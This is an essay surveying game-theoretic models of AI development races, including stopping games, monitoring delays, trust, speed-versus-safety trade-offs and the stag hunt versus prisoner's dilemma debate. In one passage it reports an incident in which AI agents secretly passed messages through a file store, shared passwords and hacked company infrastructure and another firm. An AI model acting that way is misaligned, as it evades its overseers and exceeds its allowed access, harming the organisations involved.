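A's return is the rate at which its log profit rises with its own technology. This rate equals 0.2/(1 + own technology), so it is 20% a year at the start, 4% when A's technology reaches 4, and 2% when it reaches 9. Beyond 9, A would gain less than it risks, so it stops there, and so does B. The chance of a disaster on the way is 1 − e^(−0.02 × 9), or 16.5%.

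Both firms would have done better to stop sooner. When they advance together, B's progress cancels half of what A gains from its own, so each firm's profit grows at only 0.1/(1 + technology). That rate falls to 2% when both have reached 4. If they could commit to stopping together at that point, the chance of a disaster would be 7.7%. (This is the best point for the firms. A disaster in the model costs a firm its future profits and nothing else, so everyone else might want them to stop earlier still.)

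They can't get there on their own. Suppose both have reached 4. If B stops, A can still earn an extra 4% a year by accepting a 2% risk. If B goes on, the risk continues whether or not A stops, so stopping would only put A behind. So A goes on either way, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Once they pass 9, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which A's best reply is to do whatever B does.

Making the technology safer would not make a disaster less likely in this example. If the hazard rate were 0.01 instead of 0.02, the rivals would go on to 19, and the chance of a disaster would be 17.3%, slightly higher than before. How much further they go depends on the profit formula I chose for illustration, but a lower hazard rate never makes the rivals stop earlier.

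### Why they stop where they do

Fudenberg and Koh's general result assumes perfect monitoring, meaning each firm sees at once when the other stops, and common knowledge that both are rational. They prove that the frontier then ends somewhere between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is where a firm would stop if its rival were stuck at zero. The ceiling is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it assumed the rival would stay there. In the worked example, the floor and ceiling are both 9 because B's technology has no effect on A's percentage return.

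The proof of the ceiling uses backward induction, which starts from the last decision and works back. If B has already stopped when A reaches the ceiling, A would risk more than it gained by going on, so A stops.

Now suppose both firms reach the ceiling together. If A stops, B sees this immediately and has no reason to go on alone, so B stops too and the danger is over. If A goes on, the best it can hope for is to pull ahead while B stands still. By the definition of the ceiling, even that is worth less to A than stopping. So A stops, and B stops for the same reason.

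The floor follows from the assumption about returns. The last firm to stop has a rival at zero or above. Its return is therefore at least as high as it would be with a rival stuck at zero, so it won't stop before the floor. The two firms won't stop together before the floor either, because each would rather wait a moment, see the other stop and carry on alone.

The gap between floor and ceiling is how much further a firm can go with an active rival than with an inactive one. The worked example has no gap, because A would go to 9 even if B stayed at zero. B therefore does not enlarge the race in that sense. The harm comes only from each firm ignoring the damage its progress does to the other.

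The answer is different when firms compete for market share. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's profit grows with its own technology and its share of the market, and the hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially. With one set of parameters, the floor is about 1.9 and the ceiling about 3.5. The chance of a disaster is 44% by the time firms reach the floor and 78% by the time they reach the ceiling, and in one equilibrium both firms go all the way to the ceiling. An active rival matters so much here because a firm level with its rival still has half the market to win, while a firm far ahead of an inert rival already has most of it.

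In every equilibrium, the firms either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different points below it. Stopping early can make sense when returns depend strongly on the rival's position. If firm A stops at a low level, firm B has less to gain from continuing and stops sooner than it otherwise would. Firm A accepts second place in return for less danger.

### When news of a stop arrives late

A is willing to stop at the ceiling because B will see this and stop too. If B finds out only after a delay, B takes the profits in the meantime and the danger continues.

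Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a technology so dangerous that both firms would stop immediately if each knew the other would. If time is measured in years, the hazard rate is 1, so a disaster arrives after an average of one year of continued development. Stopping together is worth 10 years of current profit to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.18 years, and stopping while the rival never notices is worth 0.74 years.

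If B takes long enough to notice that A has stopped, A would rather race than stop first, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium. In this example, the average delay has to be at least 15 years, even though the disaster takes only about a year. With a 15-year delay, B has a one-in-sixteen chance of noticing before the disaster, but stopping together is worth so much more than racing that A is indifferent between stopping first and racing. Slow monitoring is therefore a weaker obstacle here than one might expect. Even when the delay is longer, there are also equilibria in which both firms stop.

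When news travels faster than this, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each wants to stop second, because the firm that does gains on its rival during the delay and ends up with better technology. They therefore play a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will stop first. If monitoring is fast, they can't sensibly hold out for long, because stopping second brings only a small advantage and every day of waiting harms both. Fudenberg and Koh show that the expected overshoot past the ceiling then shrinks roughly in line with the average delay.

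The news in the model is always true. A real company could announce that it had stopped and secretly continue, so the delay that matters is how long a rival needs to confirm the stop, which may be much longer than the announcement takes.

### When the rival may never stop

So far both firms have known that the other is rational. Now suppose that each might be a "crazy type" that never stops. The label is a little harsh, since a company might behave this way because it thinks the danger is small or because a government insists that it continue. Let trust be the probability that each firm gives to the other being rational. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

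- Low trust: every equilibrium is a race that continues until the disaster.
- Middle trust: rational firms may stop at once or race forever, and both are equilibria.
- High trust: racing forever is not an equilibrium, because it pays to stop first and let a rational rival follow. There is a limit on how likely two rational firms are to race forever, and it falls with the square of the odds that a rival is rational.

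Low trust can do more damage than a long delay because it leaves only a bad equilibrium, whereas a long delay adds that equilibrium without removing the good ones.

At some levels of trust, speeding up detection can first eliminate early stopping and then, as detection gets faster still, restore it. The table uses the same dangerous technology as before, with the odds that the rival is rational set at 0.09, a probability of about 8%. Each number is the average value to A of one course of action, in years of current profit.

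| Average delay | Stop together now | Wait for proof that B stopped | Stop first | Race forever | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 years | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 | Stopping now and racing forever are both equilibria |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 | Every equilibrium races forever |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 | Racing forever is not an equilibrium |

Suppose the firms plan to stop together today. If proof that B had stopped would take 3.3 years to reach A, A does best to stop as planned, because a disaster would probably happen before the proof arrived if A kept going. If the delay is one year, A does better to keep going until it has proof. But B reasons in the same way, so neither stops and no proof ever arrives. A one-year delay is also still too long for A to benefit from stopping first, because B would take too long to follow.

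With a six-month delay, a rational B would follow soon enough to make stopping first worthwhile. Early stopping is possible again, but now one firm stops first and the other follows. In this example, early stopping is possible only when the average delay is above about 2.3 years or below about seven months.

With these parameters, this effect occurs only when trust is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, stopping first is already worthwhile by the time detection is fast enough for waiting for proof to undermine the plan to stop together, so faster detection never leaves the firms without a way to stop.

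Restoring early stopping at 8% trust would also prevent very few disasters, because both firms are rational less than 1% of the time and disaster is certain if either is not. At 50% trust and a one-year delay, two rational firms race forever at most 1.5% of the time, but there is a 75% chance that at least one firm is the type that never stops. Monitoring helps rational firms recognize each other, but it doesn't make the other type stop.

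Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew the lesson "trust, but verify" in *Import AI 468*. He wrote that a slowdown would need ways for companies to share information about their AI development and tools to check it, much as nuclear arms control did. The model mostly supports this. It also suggests that learning whether a rival would stop is more useful than finding out quickly that it has stopped, because learning whether it would stop can raise trust itself, while quick detection only helps firms act on the trust they have.

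### How much depends on the assumptions

The argument for the ceiling also holds for more than two firms. Each firm that stops knows that the others will see it and stop in turn, until the last one stops too. But the ceiling can rise with the number of rivals. Extending the market-share example from two firms to five raises the ceiling from about 3.5 to 4.3, because each firm starts with a smaller share and has more to win. Trust also becomes harder to sustain. If each of four rivals has a 90% chance of being rational, the chance that all four are is only 66%, and a single firm that never stops is enough to keep the danger going.

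The firms in the model also agree on the hazard rate. Suppose instead that, in the first worked example, A thinks it is 0.02 and B thinks it is 0.01. B will go on to 19 whatever A does. A can't reduce the danger by stopping at 9, so it may as well keep up, and both end at 19. By A's estimate, the chance of a disaster is then 32%, about twice what it was when they agreed. The more optimistic firm decides how far both go, even though neither is irrational and each sees everything the other does.

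Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent, citing the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure. This is plausible for a company that dissolves its research division, but less so for one that pauses a training run and keeps its staff and data centers. If B could restart, A could no longer count on the danger being over once both had stopped, and the backward induction would lose its last step. But A could also restart if B did, and that threat might deter B from restarting. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a separate model in which firms can reverse their pauses.

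Firms in *Racing to Ruin* also have only two speeds, full and zero, so they can't slow down to let safety research catch up. Speed was part of the concern that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki raised in September 2026, when, according to Axios, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Firms in the model also can't divide their resources between speed and safety, as they can in Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*.

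The most important assumption is probably that the danger ends when development does. Some dangers do arise during development. Clark describes an incident in which AI agents at OpenAI discovered they could leave each other messages in a file store, used the messages to share passwords and techniques, and broke into the company's infrastructure. They then hacked another company, Hugging Face. Ending the development of such agents would end that particular danger.

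In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model a risk that arises when the technology is deployed. They find that competition can lead firms to release too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or to hold back to learn from a rival's experience. Firms in *Racing to Ruin* have no such reason to hold back, because they already know the hazard rate.

In an online appendix, Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard that stays at the level it had reached when both firms stopped. Stopping then avoids only the additional danger that further progress would have created. If the hazard rate is constant, as in the first worked example, further progress adds no danger, so the ceiling disappears and neither firm ever has a reason to stop. If the hazard rises steeply enough with the technology, there is a ceiling again, and patience now matters, because more patient firms give more weight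 to the danger that remains after they stop.

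## Why would a company race when winning has negative expected value?

Suppose that winning an AI race safely is worth 100 to a company, and that a disaster would cost every company 300, including any that stayed out. If one company races alone, there is a 40% chance of a disaster. If two race, the chance is 42%, and each is equally likely to win. Company A's average payoffs are:

| | B stays out | B races |
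|---|---|---|
| A stays out | 0 | −120 |
| A races | −60 | −97 |

The −60 comes from a 60% chance of gaining 100 and a 40% chance of losing 300. The −97 comes from a 29% chance of winning safely and a 42% chance of a disaster.

If B stays out, A does best to stay out too. But if B races, A is in danger whatever it does. Joining adds two percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which lowers A's expected payoff by 6, but it also gives A a 29% chance of a prize worth 100. So A races, even though a company certain to win would still expect to lose 68. As in the stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for both companies to race, and also for both to stay out.

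With these payoffs, a company should race only if it is at least 72% sure that its rival will, so the bad equilibrium, in which both race, is fairly fragile.

### A cost that staying out does not avoid

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes this logic further. Two developers each decide when to deploy a powerful AI, and the first to do so wins. Let q be the chance that the AI is safe, V its value, D the cost of a disaster to each developer, and I the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

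Leader: qV − (1 − q)D − I

Follower: −(1 − q)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever qV exceeds I, however bad the disaster would be.

If q is 0.6, D is 300 and I is 12, a developer would rather lead than follow once the AI is worth more than 20. But deployment has a positive expected value only if the AI is worth more than 220. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region", where developers deploy at an expected loss. If the disaster cost 600 instead of 300, the region would stretch from 20 to 420.

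This surprising result depends on two assumptions. The first is that if one developer doesn't deploy, the other will. Tan defends this by saying that the race is already under way, and contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the developers choose before the race starts. In that model, mutual restraint is an equilibrium if a disaster would do more harm than the first-mover advantage is worth. The two models conflict less than they seem to, because Tan's assumes the rival will race, while the other allows that it might not.

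The second assumption is that deploying first adds nothing to the danger. In the opening example, A's entry raised the chance of a disaster from 40% to 42%, so the expected losses from disaster didn't quite cancel. If the loss from a disaster were more than 1,450 instead of 300, that two-point increase would be enough to keep A out even if B raced. Tan also assumes that safety improves with time, so a developer who could delay its rival by waiting would have another reason to wait.

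The incentive to race is stronger if each developer thinks its own AI is safer. Suppose A believes that its AI has a 60% chance of being safe and B's has only 50%. With D at 300, deploying before B is worth an extra 30 to A, because it lowers the chance of a disaster by 10 percentage points. That is more than the cost of deploying, so A would deploy first even if the AI were worth nothing. The worse A thinks a disaster would be, the more it wants to be first. B may believe the same about itself, though they can't both be right.

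### Speed against safety

Companies choose how carefully to race as well as whether to race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but slows the firm down.

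When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Once the number of firms exceeds a critical market size, the expected value of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative for each firm, but firms still race.

A much cruder model, with invented numbers, shows how such a cutoff can arise. In it, N equal firms share the pool, and each puts a fraction s into speed. A firm's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its speed, and if it wins, the chance of a disaster is s. As before, a safe win is worth 100 and a disaster is worth −300 to everyone.

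Suppose every firm is at s and one of them adds a little speed. For each unit added, its chance of winning rises by 2(N − 1)/(N²s), and winning instead of losing is worth 100(1 − s). But the firm wins 1/N of the time, and when it does, the extra speed makes it more likely to lose the 100 and pay the 300. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

2(N − 1)/(N²s) × 100(1 − s) = 400/N

This simplifies to s/(1 − s) = (N − 1)/(2N).

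| Firms | Share of resources spent on speed | Chance of a disaster | Expected value of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 20 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | 27% | −9 |
| 10 | 31% | 31% | −24 |

The critical market size here is three. With a fourth firm, winning is worth −9 on average, but no firm drops out because losing is worth −82. Dziuda explained the result the same way to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A catastrophe would also hit firms that stayed out, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

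Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the chance of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. Below it, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms can increase safety as well as speed, but above it they make AGI more dangerous. A likely reason is that extra resources bring the end of the race closer, so a firm that expects to do well out of AGI can be patient, while one that expects a bad outcome has more reason to try to win before another firm does.

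So a limit on computing power could backfire in a concentrated industry and help in a crowded one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. But a regulator would need to know which side of the cutoff the industry was on, and that depends on how likely doom is and how much firms value winning. No one can measure either well.

Commitments can help too. If one of the two firms in the table binds itself to spend only 10% on speed, the other's best reply falls from 20% to about 13.5%, because it needs less speed to win and has less to fear from losing. The first firm's average payoff rises from −20 to about −5, and the second's from −20 to about 19. But the first firm would do even better by breaking its word and raising its spending to about 16%, so a promise alone is not enough. Bueno de Mesquita adds that this kind of problem may explain why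 AI companies call for regulation. A rule that binds everyone can be in a company's own interest, because it eases the pressure to cut corners.

The effect of one company's restraint depends heavily on how the race is modeled. In the illustrative calibration of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three labs each put half of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce their share only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, compared with 6% if all three made the same cut. A small cut by one lab could make the others speed up. They slow down in response only if the prize is worth more than three times what each surviving lab keeps whether it wins or loses, or more than 15 times if there are five labs.

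The last policy that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider is a government project that puts safety ahead of speed. It could offer a safer route to AGI and lead private firms to be more careful, but it would also add another rival. In the crude model, if a public project of equal size that spends 10% on speed joins two private firms, the firms still spend about 20% on speed, and the chance of a disaster falls only to 19% because the careful project seldom wins. A public project would need enough resources to compete seriously.

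### Who is ahead, and who knows it

The theory of AI races has included a trade-off between speed and safety since *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that paper's model, each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability one minus that team's safety level. The model also includes "enmity", which is how bad a rival's success is for a team. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

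They compared teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give these chances of a disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The first row shows most clearly why extra teams add danger. Cutting safety by one point out of a hundred raises a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point, however many teams there are. But the team's lower safety matters only if that team wins, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five. Cutting safety is therefore worth it for a team when there are five teams, but not when there are two.

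Knowing where rivals stand adds danger because a team can see how much it needs to cut safety to stay competitive. If everyone knows that the leader is 0.3 ahead, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, the highest it can choose without letting a rival who takes no precautions catch up. That leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

Neither result holds in every case, even in this model. When capability matters a great deal and teams know only their own, adding teams can reduce the danger. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of a disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

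Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, traced the danger of shared knowledge to the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. In their model, luck partly determines the winner, and a "decisiveness" setting controls how much a lead counts. Rivals compete harder if they learn that they are level and relax if they learn that they are far apart. When a lead is very decisive, the first effect is stronger, as Armstrong and colleagues found. At more moderate levels, the second is often stronger, which makes a race safer when everyone knows everyone's capability than when each rival knows only its own.

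Luck gives careless laggards a better chance of winning, but it also reduces what a company gains by being careless. On balance, Emery and colleagues found that more decisive races, where luck matters less, were at least as dangerous under most of the conditions they tried. In AI, several companies often have models of similar quality, and customers can switch between them. If that remains true, secrecy about capability may do more harm than good. But if a small lead could grow into a permanent one, the older warning would apply again.

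The model also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The danger depends on a weighted average of the winner's and loser's safety, and it grows as the loser's weight increases. Losers tend to be the teams that cut corners most, and when safety depends on everyone's contribution, each team has a reason to leave the work to others.

In these models, each team chooses its safety level once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states instead learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker but safer version, or wait. A state that is behind might catch up if it waits, but its rival might deploy first. Enmity again measures how bad it is to lose, but losing is always less bad than a disaster.

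Whether a close race is safer than a lopsided one depends on the enmity between the rivals and on how far behind the laggard is. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is very weak, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard has a real chance, it gambles, and the danger falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a running race, where the runner most tempted to take a shortcut is a little behind, not level with the leader or hopelessly far back. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) later found that people who fell behind took more risks.

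Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one of their examples, with low enmity, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits. Above 20%, there is one in which the leader waits too. So cutting the risk from 21% to 16% could lead two cautious states to race, though a large enough cut would still make them safer.

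In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, faster racing offsets only part of the gain from more productive safety research. A 25% increase in that productivity would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same research share. Because they race faster, the chance falls only to 66%, so about a quarter of the gain is lost.

### Why recklessness persists

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) describes a race that a few careful companies can't make safer. Each player decides how powerful a technology to develop. As in *Racing to Ruin*, the danger depends only on the most advanced technology, which causes a disaster for everyone if it crosses an unknown threshold. If there is no disaster, the players compete for a prize, and more powerful technology gives a player a better chance of winning it.

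A player behind the front-runner can therefore become more powerful without adding to the danger, so it has no reason to hold back. In equilibrium, everyone goes equally far, even if they disagree about how much risk the prize is worth. How far they can agree to go depends only on the most reckless player, because it has the most to gain from pulling ahead. If everyone else has already gone as far as possible, one player's restraint achieves nothing, so maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium.

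Polborn opens with the fear, in 1942, that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. He later decided to go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million. In Polborn's model, a scruple like Compton's makes no difference if a rival willing to take more risk can match him.

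The prize doesn't have to be large for this to happen. Suppose that winning is worth a tenth of what a disaster would cost, and that the chance of a disaster rises steadily with power. With two players, if being 10% more powerful gives odds of 4 to 3 in the contest, the best equilibrium has a 6.7% chance of disaster. If it gives odds of 17 to 1, the chance is 42%. The danger comes mainly from how much a small lead is worth. (In the opening example of this section, by contrast, it comes from the belief that the other company will race.)

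### Do more rivals make the race more dangerous?

According to Polborn, two rivals are the worst case. If a player 10% ahead of a rival is favored 17 to 1 over that rival, the chance of disaster in the best equilibrium is about 34% with ten players, compared with 42% with two. Polborn's formula gives 21% for ten players, but it rules out only gains from small steps ahead of the others, and a player at that point could still gain by going about 10% further. More players therefore reduce the risk in this example, but by less than the formula suggests.

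This seems to contradict both Armstrong and colleagues and Polborn's later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who can cause the disaster.

Suppose N equal companies are in a contest like Tullock's, and one takes a small step ahead. Its chance of winning rises in proportion to (N − 1)/N², which is largest when N is 2, because one more step matters less in a crowd. If only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, the extra risk hurts the company only when it wins, or 1/N of the time. If any company's AI can cause one, the extra risk always counts. Leaving out the size of the prize and of the disaster, the gain compares with the cost as follows:

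| Companies | Gain ÷ cost if only the winner can cause a disaster | Gain ÷ cost if the most reckless company can, win or lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Extra rivals make recklessness more tempting in the middle column and less tempting in the last one. (Extra rivals also leave each company with a smaller expected prize, and so with less to lose in a disaster. Polborn therefore assumes that the prize is worth no more to anyone than avoiding a disaster.)

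Both columns describe a possible danger from AI. If the worst risk is that the first superhuman system turns against people, the winner's precautions matter most. But a company that is behind in the race could also build an AI that escapes during testing. Polborn's version of this second case has a single threshold for everyone, so ten companies at the same level are no more likely to cross it than one. If each company could have its own accident, ten careful companies might be more dangerous than two careless ones.

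*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* compares two ways of counting those accidents. If the total danger at a given research share stays fixed as labs are added, each lab is responsible for less of it and races harder. Two labs put 11% of their computing power into research, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, labs can become more careful as their number rises above three, but the total danger still rises in every case the paper calculates.

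The source of a new company's resources also matters. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, more firms divide the same pool of resources, as when a company splits in two. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each new lab adds its own computing power, as when a new investor or government enters the race. A merger reverses a split, but it doesn't necessarily reverse the addition of computing power, because the merged company may keep all of both companies' chips.

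## When can rivals slow down together without an outside enforcer?

In September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause in AI development. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, the best response to a rival that races is to race too, so Bessent could be right whichever game the AI race resembles.

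The two games differ in what America should do if China paused. If racing would still be better for America, an agreement needs someone to enforce it. If pausing would be better, an agreement could last because both sides would want to keep it.

### Is racing still the best reply to a rival that stops?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, models two countries that each choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline speed or accelerate by doing less to reduce risk. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to get AGI first. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, which represents dangers such as a loss of control over AI or a war between great powers.

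Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20, and that a country at baseline speed has a 25% chance of beating one that accelerates. Country A's average payoffs are:

| Shared cost | A's choice | B stays at baseline | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Baseline | 60 | 30 |
| 10 | Accelerate | 70 | 50 |
| 30 | Baseline | 60 | 10 |
| 30 | Accelerate | 50 | 30 |

If B accelerates, A bears the shared cost whatever it does, so it accelerates too. If B stays at baseline, accelerating raises A's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%, which is worth 20. That is enough to tempt A when the shared cost is 10, but not when it is 30. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

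(0.5 − x) × (value of coming first − value of coming second) > shared cost,

where x is the slower country's chance of winning. If the shared cost is larger than the left-hand side, the game is a stag hunt. So despite their title, Abraham and colleagues leave open which game the AI race is.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, responds to the commentator Hunter Ash. Ash had argued that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI, because a country that has held back can't retaliate once its rival has switched on a working superintelligence. He concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

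In the essay's model, nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence. If one side builds it alone, there is a probability q of doom, and otherwise that side wins. Let W be the value of winning and D the size of the loss from doom. Building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is better than nothing only if

q < W/(W + D).

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the cutoff is 50%, as Ash thought. If doom is nine times as bad, the cutoff is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the cutoff is 1%. Above the cutoff, the game is a stag hunt.

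The harm from losing the race doesn't appear in this formula, because nobody can lose to a rival that has stopped. So fear of a Chinese victory, however strong, can't by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

But it can still prevent an agreement. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good. If the chance of doom is 12%, just above the cutoff, a country should hold back only if it is at least 81% sure that its rival will too. If the chance of doom is 20%, it needs to be only 44% sure. But if losing were five times as bad as winning is good, that 44% would rise to 71%. These figures suggest how hard it could be to provide verification and assurance, which the essay concludes is the hard part of a treaty.

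A reader of the essay raised a different problem. Building superintelligence quickly might determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. A leader who thinks this way might value winning as much as they fear doom, which would put the cutoff back at 50%. Leaders may therefore face a prisoner's dilemma even if their countries are in a stag hunt.

### The Trojan horse race

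Katja Grace, on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, uses an analogy to distinguish what people are doing from what is in their interest. Several cities are each trying to pull a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy agents. Grace asks whether seeing other cities do this would be enough to make you want the biggest horse in your own town square.

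In the Trojan horse image, enemy agents in a rival's horse would sack only the rival's city, so a city that expected them in its own horse should leave it outside whatever the others did. But a company that holds back on AI could still be harmed by a rival's AI. Its decision is therefore a stag hunt, in which holding back is the best choice only if the others hold back too.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum express a similar doubt with a payoff table in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). If both countries hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it still gets 3, but its rival gets 0. They think winning the race is worth less than it seems, because a decisive advantage requires someone to stay in control of the leading AI, and that becomes less likely if AIs are rapidly building better AIs.

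*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, as people who want America to race often assume, then a race also raises the risk of war between great powers and the risk of losing control of the AI.

### When one rival is ahead

The models so far treat the rivals as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a gap between them. Each country can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to put safety first, which removes that risk but lowers its chance of winning. A safe win is worth 1.

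The table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all contest in which luck plays a fairly small part. In the last column, the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both countries made the same choice.

| Cost of a catastrophe | Level rivals | One rival well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pausing and both racing are equilibria | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
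| 5 | Both pausing and both racing are equilibria | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

At a cost of 2, level rivals could agree to pause, but an agreement between a leader and a laggard would fail. The laggard would race while the leader paused, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which it considers worth the danger. The leader would pause anyway, because it would probably still win. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". At a cost of 5, the gap between leader and laggard makes a pause easier. The leader would pause whatever the laggard did, so neither would have to trust the other, whereas level rivals still would.

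Roussel and colleagues argue that the world is moving down this table. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that governments later founded. This is evidence that more people are worried, but movement down the table depends on how a country's leaders weigh the danger against the value of winning. Bessent also said that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". Leaders may have other reasons to discount the danger. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a government facing an election may put short-term advantage ahead of the country's long-term interest.

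The models also disagree partly because they assume different agreements between the rivals. In the LessWrong essay, a pause means that nobody builds superintelligence, so both sides give up the prize. In the other two models, the technology still arrives, but more safely, and someone still wins.

An agreement to slow down is easier to keep than an agreement to halt. In the RAND example, where winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 20, suppose that racing can cause a disaster worth −300. If B has given up AGI, A gains by racing as long as the chance of disaster is below 25%. If B is only going slowly, A has an even chance of winning safely without racing, so it gains by racing only if the chance of disaster is below about 5%. Agreements to slow down may therefore work at levels of danger where agreements to halt would not.

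### What changes when rivals can respond

In all of these games, each side chooses once, but real rivals can watch each other and change course. Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which the two countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each country stays at baseline speed as long as the other does, and if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on, a threat game theorists call a grim trigger.

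In the row with a shared cost of 10, a single choice is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the countries choose repeatedly, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. A country that breaks away gets better odds for only one round, which is worth 2 on average. Both countries then accelerate until AGI arrives, which leaves it 10 worse off. So it should keep to the baseline unless a round of accelerating alone brings in at least 9 in ordinary profits. If the countries knew which round would be the last, the agreement would unravel by backward induction, because neither could be punished for breaking away in that round.

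Fudenberg and Koh model this kind of response in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, written in September 2026 after Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier". The two firms in their model can choose any speed from zero to full and change it at any moment, whereas a firm that stops in *Racing to Ruin* can never restart.

A safety threshold represents the state of alignment research or of society's readiness. It advances at a fixed rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Neither firm is in danger while the more advanced one is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both face a hazard that either stays constant or rises with the firm's distance above the threshold. The hazard continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

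Until a disaster ends both firms' profits, each firm earns

exp(αA − βB),

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Since α is greater than β, equal progress enriches both. With α at 0.30 and β at 0.25, a firm that advances one unit alone raises its profit by 35% and cuts its rival's by 22%. If both advance one unit, each firm's profit rises by only 5%.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. A firm that races goes at full speed whatever happens. If both firms pace and are level at the threshold, they advance along it together at speed g. If they are level above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, unless they are so far above it that waiting isn't worthwhile. If one firm falls behind, it goes at full speed until it catches up, and the firm ahead chooses between slowing down to wait for it and racing on.

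### A worked example

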